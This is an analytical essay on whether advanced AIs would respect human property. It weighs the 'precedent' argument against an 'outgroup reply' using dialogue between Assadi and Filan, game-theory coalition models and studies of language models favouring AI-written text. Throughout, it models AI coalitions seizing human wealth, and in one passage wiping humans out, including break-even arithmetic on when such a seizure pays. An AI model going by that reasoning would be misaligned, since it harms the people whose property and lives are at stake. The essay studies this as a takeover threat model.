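Mijic's general claim is more serious, but it mainly supports property rights among players whose power might rise or fall. An AI that is strong today could be weak in ten years, so it has reason to want a rule that protects weak AIs. If everyone is sure that humans will never be strong again, a rule that protects every AI but no humans would protect each AI just as well if it became weak, and would also let it share in the humans' wealth. Humans would be safe only if AIs doubted that a rule excluding humans would last.

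### Whether animals are a fair comparison

Critics of the precedent argument often cite animals. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people never respected the property rights of dodos, and that the few legal protections animals have, such as those for pets and ecosystems, follow human values and tastes. *The Problem* notes that after the automobile was invented, people didn't keep trading with horses but turned the surplus into glue. But horses had never owned anything, so their fate shows what can happen to obsolete workers and is little evidence of what would happen to obsolete owners.

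Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. He borrows Grace's example that ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and the pay to them. He told Filan he would even like to give mosquitoes fake blood in exchange for not biting people. Humans can understand an offer, so he thinks AIs would not face this obstacle to trading with them.

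Filan thought the comparison with ants might be closer than that. Advanced AIs might organise their economy in ways that humans could understand no better than ants understand a joint-stock company. Humans could still sweep the floor when told to, but involving them in anything important might be too much work for the AIs. Assadi answered that the human economy already has such gaps in understanding. A man who sells ice cream on the beach may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. In Assadi's view, people take part at whatever level they can understand, as long as everyone started in the same property system.

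The ice cream seller is safe from Amazon partly because Amazon doesn't control the courts and police that protect him. In the disputed scenario, AIs would make and enforce the law. The example shows that two parties can share a property system despite a large difference in sophistication, but it doesn't explain why the stronger party would keep that system if it could rewrite the rules.

Filan then raised the right not to be killed, which animals do seem to grasp. A pig can't understand a lease, but in some sense it understands that it doesn't want to die, and people kill pigs anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't respect that right in humans. Feral hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and he thought chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs. He added that his own argument would be much weaker if humans went around killing AIs.

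Filan pointed out that the precedent argument doesn't depend on how the victims behave. On Assadi's account, a strong AI spares humans because it fears what a still stronger AI might do to it. By the same reasoning, people should spare pigs for fear that AIs will follow their example, but people still eat them. Assadi answered that most people have never considered that AIs might one day be able to copy them, whereas AIs will know that other AIs are coming. He said he might have to think about becoming a vegetarian again. Filan observed that vegetarians seem to be a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who have certainly considered the possibility.

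This is only Filan's impression, but it is awkward for Assadi, because these people understand the argument and fear a stronger successor. They have an excuse that a coalition of AIs would lack, because someone who gives up pork bears the whole burden and barely changes the example humanity sets, while a coalition that spared human property would set the example for everyone at once.

The outgroup reply predicts a society in which one group has secure property and another has none, and the treatment of animals is better evidence that such a society can last. People have killed animals and taken their land for thousands of years without losing trust in each other. A bank doesn't charge a pig farmer more interest because he slaughters pigs, and his customers don't fear for their own safety. But this supports only a narrower point, because pigs were never members of the property system, so nobody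 saw them expelled and had to wonder who else might lose their membership. Humans would be founding members, so AIs that expelled them might have to wonder.

### A fixed marker and independent trust

The dispute as it stands assumes that AIs have enough force to take human property. The outgroup reply then depends on a stable trait that separates targets from everyone else. The robbed humans would be biological, but they would also be idle and weak, so a weak AI close to obsolescence couldn't be sure which trait had made them targets. It would be safe if all other AIs understood the rule as allowing theft only from biological beings and expected each other to keep understanding it that way.

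The reply also depends on AIs having reasons to trust one another that have nothing to do with how they treat humans. The farmer's neighbours have such reasons, since they have traded with him for years and could take him to court. If AIs had them too, they could estimate the chance of being robbed by other AIs at close to zero, and seeing humans robbed wouldn't change that estimate. Without them, an AI would have to judge other AIs partly by how they treated other owners, including the humans they had just robbed.

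## When fear of being next holds a coalition back: small models

An AI deciding whether to help rob humans would have to weigh its share of what was taken against the risk to its own property. Writers on both sides mostly make this comparison without numbers. Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer, and two models from political economy help explain where the risk would come from.

### How much risk the loot would justify

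Suppose, as an illustration that comes from none of those writers, that humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. The AIs' combined share rises from 1 − *h* to 1, so each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If humans owned 5 percent, an AI with $95 million would end up with $100 million.

Suppose the seizure also adds a probability *q* that the AI will later lose everything. On average, the AI then has (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) times its original wealth, which is a loss whenever *q* is greater than *h*. If humans own 5 percent of all wealth, robbing them leaves an AI poorer on average when it adds more than 5 percentage points to the AI's risk of losing everything.

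The seizure might also frighten owners into investing less. If that costs every AI a fraction *c* of its wealth, the break-even risk falls to (*h* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

| Humans' share of wealth | What an AI with $100 would have after the seizure | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if lost investment costs 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200.00 | 50 points | 49 points |
| 5% | $105.26 | 5 points | 3.1 points |
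| 1% | $101.01 | 1 point | never pays |
| 0.1% | $100.10 | 0.1 points | never pays |

A small human share of wealth strengthens the precedent argument because an AI would gain little by taking it and could still lose everything. If humans owned a thousandth of all wealth, an AI would have reason to leave them alone even if it thought that seizing their property added only slightly more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of its own ruin. In the bottom two rows, as with Alaska, lost investment alone would leave the takers poorer.

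But if *q* and *c* are both zero, no human share is small enough to be safe. According to the outgroup reply, both would be close to zero, in which case the AIs would gain by taking even the last thousandth. That gain would be so tiny that a tiny doubt about one another would cancel it. The reply therefore works only if AIs are more certain of one another the less humans own.

The relevant risk is the one that the seizure causes, which may be smaller than the one it reveals. In the earlier example, an AI saw other AIs rob humans and raised its estimate, from 1 percent to 10 percent, of the chance that they would rob any weak owner. If they had been willing to do so all along, preventing the seizure would have kept the AI ignorant without making it safer. The seizure adds to the danger only if it makes a later one easier, as Grace thinks it would. But a frightened owner invests less whether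 the seizure caused the danger or only revealed it.

Even if the seizure caused the whole 9-point increase, the AI would lose nothing unless it became weak. If it had an even chance of becoming weak, its added risk would be 4.5 points. That would be slightly too little to stop it from taking its share of humans' 5 percent, but it would be enough if humans owned 4 percent.

The rule leaves out several things, including the cost of the seizure, which has the same effect as lost investment. If seizing and reorganising the property used up 1 percent of the AIs' wealth, the break-even risk in the 5 percent case would fall to about 4 percentage points.

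Another is time, because an AI that lost everything in a century would have had the use of its wealth until then. If half the value it would ever get from its wealth came before the loss, it could accept a risk of 10 points in the 5 percent case. Fast growth lowers the risk it could accept, because more of that value would come later, when the AI could still lose it.

The rule also assumes that AIs care only about their average wealth. Suppose ruin meant losing nine-tenths of everything. An AI that cared only about the average would accept up to 5.6 percentage points of added risk of ruin to take its share of the 5 percent. An AI that valued every doubling of its wealth equally would accept only 2.2 points. People are usually cautious in this way, since a second million improves a life less than the first. Assadi's paperclip maximizer might take risks that a human millionaire would refuse,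 because its second million buys as many paperclips as its first.

The break-even risk also depends on how the AIs divide the property taken from humans. If AIs with 51 percent of the AIs' wealth kept all the property taken, their break-even risk in the 5 percent case would rise from 5 points to about 9.4. A narrow coalition therefore has more reason to go ahead than a broad one, although the AIs it leaves out would gain nothing and might oppose it.

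Most seriously, the rule treats the AIs as if they decided together. Suppose 60 of 100 equally strong AIs are ready to rob the humans, and 51 are enough. No single AI can stop the seizure by staying out. An AI that stays out faces the added risk anyway and misses its share of the loot, so it should join even if *q* is far above *h*. Conversely, if each AI expects the others to refuse, none has a reason to try. The fear of setting a precedent can restrain a group whose members all expect each other to hold back, but it gives an AI little reason to hold back alone.

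### When removing one player endangers another

A seizure could also endanger an AI by changing the balance of power, even if it taught nobody anything new. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin developed a theory of purges in regimes that have no rules for an orderly transfer of power and nothing to stop members of the ruling group from getting rid of one another.

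Each player in their model has a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, a group can expel everyone else if it holds more than half of the power still in the game. Expelled players lose their power and income for good, and the survivors share the income in proportion to their power. No player can make a binding promise to spare another, though AIs might be able to.

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing coalition strong enough to throw out the other members. Because the definition refers to itself, one can apply it by starting with the smallest groups. A single player is self-enforcing because there is nobody else to throw him out. Two players of unequal power are not, because the stronger has more than half of their combined power and can throw out the weaker.

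Suppose three players, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, since even A and B together outweigh C. But the stronger of the remaining two would then remove the weaker. If B and C removed A, C would remove B. B can foresee this, so it refuses to join C. A refuses to join either B or C for the same reason. No player holds a majority alone, so all three survive.

The economist Gordon Tullock, quoted in a later paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, thought that a junta would tend to shrink to one man, as it excluded members whose plots had failed or as one member's plot succeeded. The example with 3, 4 and 5 shows why it might stop shrinking earlier. Each player is selfish and could profit from a purge today, but the weaker member of every possible pair needs the third player for protection.

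This is the fear of being next in a very pure form, but whether it would protect humans depends on how much power they have. If humans with a power of 0.1 are added to the AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the three AIs can throw the humans out and still be a self-enforcing trio. None of the AIs becomes more vulnerable, so the humans lose everything.

But suppose there are only two AIs, with powers of 4 and 5, and the humans have a power of 2. If the AIs removed the humans, the stronger AI would then remove the weaker one. The weaker AI therefore refuses to take part, and the humans survive. If the humans' power were below 1, they would not survive, because the stronger AI would outweigh the weaker AI and the humans combined and could remove both at once.

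Humans with a power of 2 would do even better against AIs with 3, 4 and 5. The three AIs could still remove the humans safely, but the AIs with 3 and 4 would prefer to side with the humans and throw out the AI with 5, because each would get a larger share of the income. The AI with 3, for example, would get a third instead of a quarter. The new trio would be self-enforcing, since its strongest member would have less than half of the trio's power. Being the strongest AI can therefore be dangerous, and humans can survive among stronger players if they make useful allies.

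A stricter constitution can make matters worse for humans. In the earlier example, the humans have 2 units of power and the AIs have 4 and 5. If throwing anyone out now takes more than two-thirds of the power, the two AIs can still remove the humans, because together they have 9 of the 11 units. Afterwards, the stronger AI could not remove the weaker one, because it would need more than 6 units and has only 5. The weaker AI therefore no longer has a reason to protect the humans, and they lose everything. The outgroup reply also relies on the idea that the more secure AIs are among themselves, the less they risk by robbing someone else.

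In the disputed scenario, humans can neither win a fight nor do serious damage, so their power is close to zero. In the model, humans with too little power to affect who holds a majority lose their place in any coalition with AIs, however power is distributed among the AIs. If the coalition's AIs would be self-enforcing alone, they can throw out the humans and stay safe. If they would not be, some self-enforcing group among them can throw out everyone else, and the humans cannot prevent it.

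Assadi expects weak AIs to protect humans because they too will be obsolete one day, but adding a decline in power to the model does not support this prediction. Suppose the AI with a power of 3 will eventually fall to 0.1. The AI with a power of 5 would then have more than half of the remaining power and could throw out everyone else. The declining AI has good reason to worry about this, but defending humans would not make it safer, because keeping them and their power of 0.1 in the game would not stop the stronger AI.

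The model deals only with power and leaves out precedent. Its players know how strong everyone is and can work out every later move in advance, so a purge never changes what they think of one another. The precedent argument relies on such a change, so the model doesn't refute it, but it does remove one source of support for the argument. Rivals in a junta may spare each other because each is a useful counterweight, and their restraint is no evidence that they would spare someone who isn't useful in that way.

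### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Expectations play a larger part in the political scientist Barry Weingast's model in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). Weingast asks why rulers respect citizens' rights when they could often profit from violating them. He treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem, in which citizens can stop a ruler if they act together but may disagree about when to act.

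A ruler governs two groups of citizens, A and B, and chooses whether to take property from either. Each group then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to resist at some loss to itself. If both resist, the ruler backs down or loses power, but he can defeat either group alone. He can also pay one group not to resist, using part of what he takes from the other.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Weingast's, that each year the ruler can take 3 from A and pass 1 on to B, and that a group that resists loses 1. If the game lasts only one year, B gets 1 by keeping quiet and loses 1 by resisting, whatever A does. So B keeps quiet, A has no reason to resist alone, and the ruler takes the 3 unopposed.

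If the game continues indefinitely, the groups can do better. Suppose each will defend the other as long as the other has always done the same. If B keeps quiet once, it gains 2 this year, but A will never help it again, and the ruler will take 3 from B every later year. Let *d* be what B would give today for 1 unit next year. B does better by resisting if 2 is less than the present value of those later losses, 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which is true whenever *d* is above 0.4. Only an extremely impatient group would take the bribe. The ruler knows this and leaves both groups alone.

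The ruler can also go on robbing A forever. A has no reason to resist if it expects B to keep quiet, and B, which collects 1 every year, has no reason to resist if it expects A to submit. The ruler has no reason to rob B as well, since that might give both groups a reason to resist. Nobody can do better by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium, just as mutual defence is. The two equilibria have the same players, payoffs and patience, and differ only in what the players expect of each other.

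The strongest AIs could take the role of the ruler, with weaker AIs as group B and humans as group A. Mutual defence then fails because humans have no useful help to offer in return, so their threat never to help weaker AIs again would give those AIs no reason to defend humans.

They might have a reason if there were two groups of weaker AIs, each of which needed the other. Suppose the strongest AIs rob the humans and offer each group 1 to keep quiet. If either group kept quiet, the other would consider their alliance over, and the strongest AIs could then take 3 a year from each. The calculation is the same as before, so any group with *d* above 0.4 would defend the humans. This may be the best version of the precedent argument. It works even though the humans contribute nothing and the weaker AIs don't care about them.

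The two groups could just as well agree to respond only to attacks on AIs. Each would then let the humans be robbed, accept its payment of 1, and still come to the other's aid if the other were attacked. This is also an equilibrium, the one described in the outgroup reply. It makes both groups richer and, in the model, neither less safe.

In game theory, a focal point often decides between the two, and Myerson argues in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* that ideas of justice can supply one. He uses a game of rival claimants, in which two people want the same thing and each must either claim it or give way. Each wants to claim it if the other will give way, and to give way if the other won't. If both think that one of them has the better right to it, that person claims it and the other gives way, even if both are selfish.

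This favours the precedent argument if AIs begin in a shared property system and come to believe from it that human titles are valid. But AIs could share other ideas of justice. For instance, they might think that property belongs to those who work. After a few decades in which AIs had done all the work, this might be as obvious to them as the law of 2026.

Weingast emphasises that citizens struggle to solve the problem without organisation, because the two groups are in different positions and stand to lose from different acts. A constitution or an explicit pact can help by stating which acts both groups will resist, as a medieval merchant guild could do for traders in a foreign city. His historical case is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had driven his Whig opponents out of much of local government with the support of the rival Tories. His successor, James II, then turned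 on the Tories too, and leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Declaration of Rights then listed royal acts that both parties now regarded as illegal.

The Tories did discover that they were next, as one would expect from the precedent argument. But they had put up with the treatment of the Whigs for years, and began to resist in earnest only after becoming victims themselves. They could still repair their mistake because the Whigs remained strong enough to be useful allies. Weak AIs that changed their minds after the humans had lost everything would have no such allies. The settlement was also a pact between two parties that could each cause trouble, and such a pact need not protect those too weak to cause any.

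Another weakness of the version that protects humans is that the weaker AIs would have little reason to carry out the threat to end their alliance. Suppose both groups of weaker AIs have kept quiet while the strongest AIs robbed the humans. Their alliance is supposed to be over, but neither group has harmed the other, and both would be safer if they renewed it. If they can talk, they could agree that the humans didn't count. If each group expects this beforehand, neither will fear losing the alliance, and neither will defend the humans. The two groups of citizens in the original model also have a reason to reconcile after a betrayal, but there the victim has some reason to doubt that its partner will help next time.

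This objection is less damaging if AIs would be unsure of one another afterwards. An AI that watched its ally accept a bribe would know that the ally can be bribed. Talking might not resolve its doubts, because an unreliable ally would give the same assurances as a reliable one.

*Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, by the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui (2015), reports a laboratory test of a game of this kind. A leader decided whether to take money from a victim and share it with a beneficiary. When participants could write freely to each other instead of sending only restricted messages, the rate of successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent. So beneficiaries often give up their share to help a victim, but they do so much more reliably when they can communicate freely.

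In another experiment, on repeated play, Cason and Mui gave each role to a group instead of an individual. Groups resisted about as often as individuals did, and leaders tried to divide and conquer them about as often. Communication again helped to deter the leaders. In the calculation above, almost any degree of patience is enough to make mutual defence possible, but repetition alone did much less to bring it about than one might expect from that result.

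These results are better evidence about people than about indifferent AIs. Participants who give up money to help a victim may do so because they dislike unfairness, and talking may help them find others who dislike it too, so it is again hard to separate compassion from fear of being next. Communication would also be less clearly helpful to humans in a world of AIs, since the AIs could use it to agree on a rule that left humans out. The victims in the laboratory were also useful to anyone who wanted to resist, and humans might not be useful to AIs in that way.

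### One reckless AI among many

Even if nearly all AIs thought that robbing humans wasn't worth the risk, a few might disagree. If 200 AIs act independently and each has a 0.5 percent chance of attempting a seizure, which is Filan's figure, the chance that at least one attempts it is about 63 percent.

The break-even rule shows how one successful seizure could set off others. Before any AI has taken human property, each must weigh its share of the gains against *q*, the added risk of being next. After one has succeeded, that risk already exists and another AI adds little to it by joining in, so even a small gain is worth having. The deterrent is therefore strongest before the first seizure and may be almost gone afterwards.

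Assadi answered that AIs might police one another. With 200 AIs, the expected number of attempts is one, and without policing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. Stopping 90 percent of attempts would lower that chance to about 10 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would require stopping about 99 percent of them.

This may be less difficult than it sounds if the AIs act independently. There would usually be only one or two thieves among 200. The chance of three or more is about 8 percent, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4 percent. The others would vastly outnumber the thieves and could return the property before anyone else thought of joining them. Such policing could strengthen the precedent argument, since each arrest would confirm that human titles still counted.

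But AIs might not act independently. Many could be copies of one model, or could have learned from the same data and so reason alike. In the extreme case, all 200 would reach the same decision. The chance of any attempt would be 0.5 percent instead of 63 percent, but no AIs would be left to stop it. Greater similarity therefore makes attempts rarer but more likely to succeed. Humans would be in most danger between full independence and the extreme case, where the AIs differed enough for one to try but were similar enough for many to follow.

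The police would also need a reason to act. Stopping a thief involves effort or risk, and every AI would prefer to leave it to the others, as each group of citizens would in Weingast's model. AIs would intervene if they expected the system to collapse unless they did. Those that thought the thief wanted only human property might wait, or ask for a share.

Assadi's own example, white settlers stealing land from the Cherokees in the early United States, shows the difficulty. He said the government should have stopped them. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to stop Andrew Jackson, the president who took the settlers' side. Assadi blamed a bad political system or voters with bad preferences, and granted that AIs who saw humans as Jackson saw the Indians would be dangerous even under a system of property rights. He added that the usual case for AI risk is about indifferent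 AIs, not hostile ones. But an indifferent majority could also elect someone like Jackson if he promised them the land and they were confident he would stop there.

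## Whether the line between humans and AIs would be the last one drawn

An AI would need to know why other AIs had chosen to take humans' property before it could be confident that they would not take property from AIs too. If the humans were biological, idle and weak, the seizure alone would not show which of those traits had made them targets.

### Rules that fit the same seizure

| What AIs might conclude | Which AIs would worry |
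|---|---|
| Biological humans have no property rights | None |
| Owners who no longer work have no property rights | Every AI that expects to become obsolete while it still owns something |
| Owners much less capable than the majority have no property rights | Weak AIs immediately, and others once something stronger appears |

The outgroup reply assumes that everyone would settle on a rule based on biology. A rule that allowed taking property from those who don't work would worry many more AIs. Assadi told Filan that "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" is a bad norm for anyone who plans to retire, and noted that it echoes War Communism. A weak AI with a job would be safe under such a rule until it lost the job. If the rule instead allowed taking from the less capable, that AI could lose its property sooner, although the robbers would then lose its labour.

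The capability might be a single skill, such as a form of communication as far beyond human language as language is beyond animal calls. Filan imagined that AIs with this skill might exclude anyone who lacked it. But those AIs would have to wonder whether a later generation would make another such leap and exclude them in turn. Filan thought it very unlikely that humans had already made every big leap of this kind, and just as unlikely that exactly one remained.

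AIs that wanted to take human property would presumably say they would take it only from biological beings, since that would not alarm anyone whose help they needed. They would say the same thing if they planned to take retired AIs' property later, so the statement would be weak evidence of their intentions.

A small doubt could be enough to keep a weak AI out of the coalition. If humans own 5 percent of all wealth, the break-even risk is 5 percentage points. Suppose a weak AI has a 90 percent chance of becoming obsolete with savings, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone would enforce the rule against AIs if it were really about work. The weak AI should then refuse to join if it puts the chance that the rule is about work above 11 percent. An AI with only a 10 percent chance of becoming obsolete would just break even if it were certain that the rule was about work. If humans owned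 1 percent, the thresholds for these two AIs would fall to about 2 percent and 20 percent.

### Weak AIs that expect to stop working

These figures depend heavily on how many AIs expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks most will, because he expects progress to continue after AIs overtake humans. He said the weak "A" AIs would one day be useless but still own their savings. If progress continues, the same would be true of the middling "B" AIs, and of the strong "C" AIs if anything stronger were on the way.

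Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument in the discussion below his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He writes that people protect the elderly partly because they will be old themselves, and that AIs might similarly develop norms against harming "less capable agents" because more advanced AIs could one day surpass today's. This category includes both humans and outdated AIs, but a norm that covered only outdated AIs would protect an AI just as well once it became outdated.

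Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher arguing with Barnett, thought the talk of norms was misleading. Most people care about norms for their own sake, but he didn't expect AIs to. He thought the rules that mattered among AIs would be those somebody could enforce by hard power, including against the enforcers. He also thought that if AIs didn't care about humans, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe humans out and take their property, and that agents this competent would presumably manage to agree. But all AIs would gain only if those close to obsolescence were sure the rule was based on biology rather than usefulness. Byrnes assumes they would be, which Assadi and Barnett dispute.

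The order of events could determine which rule seems more likely. When the first AIs become obsolete, humans may be the only idle owners anyone has dealt with. If the AIs have just robbed them, every known idle owner will have been robbed, and the newly obsolete AIs will have no example of an idle AI that kept its savings. If instead several generations of AIs have already retired and kept everything they owned, a seizure from humans would look much more like a rule about biology, because the AIs would have seen that owners could be idle and still keep their property.

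Assadi's argument protects humans least at the beginning, when they are still rich. It might also weaken over the long run, as AIs gather evidence that retired AIs are safe. By then, though, humans would own very little, so robbing them would be worth only a very small risk.

### Upgrades, ceilings and retirement

An AI that could keep upgrading itself might never become obsolete, and would then have nothing to fear from a rule about work. Assadi asked Filan why humans couldn't keep upgrading too. Filan answered that engineers can log everything an AI learned from, examine all of its neurons, and could design AIs from the start to be easy to upgrade, whereas evolution didn't design brains for this. He called the argument speculative, because progress in AI has so far mostly meant making systems bigger and more confusing.

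Assadi replied that a digital emulation of a human brain should have similar advantages. He also thought humans could remain in the economy even if upgrading them cost more than upgrading AIs. The higher cost might be a reason not to employ people, but he didn't think it would be enough reason to take their capital. He rejected the view, which he attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, that people modified enough to do useful work in the far future would no longer be recognisably human. Assadi thought continuous modification sounded more fun than retirement, but he said his proposal didn't rely on it.

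Human upgrades would help the people who took them. But if most people declined, the remaining idle owners would all be unmodified humans, while every AI would have a job. Taking property from owners who don't work would then affect the same people as taking it on the basis of biology, so AIs would not need to care which rule was actually being applied.

A better reply to the objection draws on Assadi's observation that neither a brain nor an AI stores its values separately, so they drift as the rest of the mind changes. An upgrade could therefore change what an AI wanted. A paperclip maximizer might decline an upgrade that made it employable but less interested in paperclips, and prefer to become obsolete with its goals and savings intact. If many AIs made that choice, many would own property without working, even though upgrades were available.

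Progress might also stop. Filan found it plausible that AIs would keep improving after they had overtaken humans, but he could imagine a point at which nobody could get more out of each atom of matter. AIs built after that would not have to fear being overtaken by later ones. Assadi thought this point was far away and that the economy would keep changing even then, because much of today's productivity comes from social inventions such as better ways of managing large companies. Fads alone might put AIs out of work. Those best at making Silly Bandz, the animal-shaped rubber bands that children wore when Assadi was 12, might lose their jobs when slap bracelets came into fashion.

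The bracelet example applies only to AIs that can't learn a new trade, and a mind at the limit of what matter allows could probably learn both trades. If AIs knew when they would reach that limit, restraint would also weaken before they got there. The final generation could rob its predecessors without fear of successors. The generation before it would foresee this and expect to lose its savings however well it treated others, so it would have less reason not to rob its own predecessors. The same reasoning would apply to the generation before that. Restraint would be more likely to survive if nobody knew when the limit would be reached.

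Assadi also suggested that AIs might want to retire. They could work for a while and then enjoy their wealth, like startup founders who plan to work very hard for ten years and then sail round the world. Filan thought people retire mainly because they age, and that a company building an AI to work would prefer one with no wish to stop. Assadi agreed that the company would, and said he didn't want his argument to depend on AIs wanting to retire.

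### AIs that will always have work

Some AIs might be so capable that they wouldn't expect to become obsolete or lose a fight. Assadi's reply, the strike by weaker AIs, is the only part of his argument that gives them a reason to hold back. The weaker AIs wouldn't need to organise, because any single AI that thinks it may lose its savings has a reason to ask for more pay. If it puts the chance of losing them at 13 percent, it needs about 15 percent more to be as well off on average. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 20 of every 100 units of yearly output, and the humans' property yields 3. A 15 percent rise would cost the strongest AIs 3 units a year, all they gained from the seizure.

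The weaker AIs might not get their pay rise. An AI that had to pay for its own computing power might accept the old wage because it couldn't afford to stop working. It could also avoid having its savings taken by spending its wages as soon as it received them, as a paperclip maximizer could by buying its paperclips right away. The strongest AIs would then keep their cheap labour but lose the weaker AIs as lenders and investors, which would be a smaller loss if the weaker AIs had never saved much.

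Filan raised a more serious problem, which is that stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and replace them with copies. The rest of the United States couldn't fill Alaska with copies of its best workers, so conquest would tempt AIs more than it tempts people. The weaker AIs' threat to destroy their own hardware depends on how well others could guard it. Assadi observed that people protect computers less as they get cheaper. He has dropped his laptop many times, but nobody would have let him drop a Mark I, an early computer. Filan thought this would reverse if individual computers became extremely valuable.

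They also disagreed about whether the economy would need small AIs. Filan had heard that the largest model is often the best choice even for ordinary work because it finishes sooner, although he accepted that tiny models make sense for some tasks. If the largest model were best at nearly everything, the strongest AIs could replace strikers with copies and would have little to fear from a strike. Byrnes expects something like this. He argues that many AIs with identical goals and fast communication would have enormous economies of scale, which would leave a few very powerful AIs, perhaps only one. A strike would therefore threaten the strongest AIs only if different minds remained better at different jobs.

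### People and machines near the line

The rule about biology would reassure AIs only if they could apply it, and brain emulations are hard to classify. Filan told Assadi that he would consider a digital emulation of a human to be a human, but like an AI, an emulation runs on a computer, can copy itself and might hold a job. If the coalition robbed emulations, the rule would no longer be about biology, and other AIs would have to work out whom it covered. If the coalition spared them, rich humans who saw the seizure coming could keep their fortunes by having themselves emulated.

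Enhanced humans raise a similar difficulty, because somebody would have to decide how much of a brain could be artificial before its owner counted as an AI. Laws often draw a clear line through a continuum, such as the start of adulthood at 18. But legislatures have moved such lines. Americans aged 18 to 20 gained the vote in 1971 and lost the right to buy alcohol in the following decade. A threshold of 50 percent artificial tissue would be as clear as the age of 18, but a legislature could just as easily raise it to 60 percent.

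The coalition's best policy might be to leave every doubtful case alone. If emulations and enhanced people held a fiftieth of human wealth, sparing them would cost very little and would reassure AIs that the rule was narrow. This works as long as few people can become doubtful cases. Once people can easily do so, the coalition must either let them keep their property this way or start taking it from people who are partly machines.

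The second choice might frighten others, since the persecution reached Niemöller's congregation through people of mixed status. An AI built from a scanned human brain, or one that had merged its business with an enhanced human's, might likewise learn that others classified it differently than it had assumed.

Firms owned by both humans and AIs would probably blur the line between the two less than they seem to. Suppose AIs own 70 percent of a company and humans own 30 percent. A law that cancelled the human shares would leave the company running and make each remaining share worth about 43 percent more. The AI shareholders would profit directly, so owning the company with humans would give them no financial reason to object.

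AIs loyal to particular humans would be a greater obstacle, because they would lose something they cared about. If they held 20 percent of all AI power, a coalition that needed 51 percent would have to recruit about 64 percent of the rest. The coalition might also have to take the loyal AIs' property to stop them from giving it back to their humans. Seeing AIs lose property for siding with the wrong people could alarm any other AI that expected to be on the losing side of a later dispute. But this protection depends on the AIs staying loyal, and Assadi himself expects the values of later AIs to drift.

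### AI nationalism

Even if the line between humans and AIs is clear, AIs might not take sides along it. Assadi asks why the camps should be humans and AIs instead of mixed coalitions or, once humans matter less, coalitions of AIs alone. Present AIs don't seem to him to have an alien culture, and he says the values of most leading models are much closer to his own than the average person's are. He says more generally that natural divisions seldom lead to wars of extermination, though he allows that irrational ideology can lead to them, as in the Holocaust.

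An ideology that treated AIs as one nation could be another such exception, and Assadi told Filan he didn't rule it out. Filan suggested that there could even be Claude nationalism. Assadi expects a future of many states with different mixtures of humans and AIs, where wars and revolutions still happen and some people lose their property. He considers this quite different from a world in which AIs take everything from everyone.

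AI nationalism would weaken the precedent argument, because it would give AIs both a motive for taking human property and some assurance that they were all on the same side. Under Claude nationalism, every AI from another company would be a foreigner too, so a seizure by Claude nationalists would frighten much of the economy, as the precedent argument requires.

Filan also wondered whether trying to give AIs human values could make them more likely to hate humans. An AI with random values would probably be indifferent to people, whereas one that thought about people constantly might come to dislike them. Assadi found this plausible but wasn't convinced. He suspected that Claude was more hostile to China than was safe, and said that an AI that only wanted money for paperclips might be less likely to start a world war.

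### Whether present models favour their own kind

Researchers have begun to test whether language models favour AIs over people. In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices, seeing each pair in both orders.

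The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55 to 76 percent for the models and 29 percent for the human judges. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a response to critics, explains that the human texts were real shop listings, published abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries, and that experts typically wrote the listings and abstracts, so the machine-written texts weren't being compared with weak writing.

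Nobody told the models who had written what. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, states that the experiments tested the effect of style and didn't assume that models could recognise a machine author. The human judges in that version were a small group of research assistants. They preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the human ones 60 percent of the time, perhaps because GPT-4's were better, so Laurito and colleagues considered the result for scientific papers inconclusive.

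Still, Laurito and colleagues describe the results as evidence that models would discriminate against ordinary humans in favour of AI agents and humans who use AI. A shopkeeper who asked a model to rewrite her listings would get the same advantage as an AI. The bias separates people who use AI-written prose from people who don't, and anyone can start using it in a minute.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 valid choices from the experiment to test whether each model also preferred its own writing. After accounting for how attractive each model's text was to all the models and how much each model favored machine text in general, the remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points, but could easily have missed one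 of 3 or less.

The models could share this taste for machine writing because they learn from similar text and go through similar training. If the taste did reflect loyalty, it would be loyalty to AIs in general, as the outgroup reply requires. The choices were also erratic. In a typical run that recorded which text came first, order alone decided about 40 percent of the items. Żatuchin also notes that none of the five models is more recent than 2024, and discloses that he runs a company that sells measurements of how AIs describe brands.

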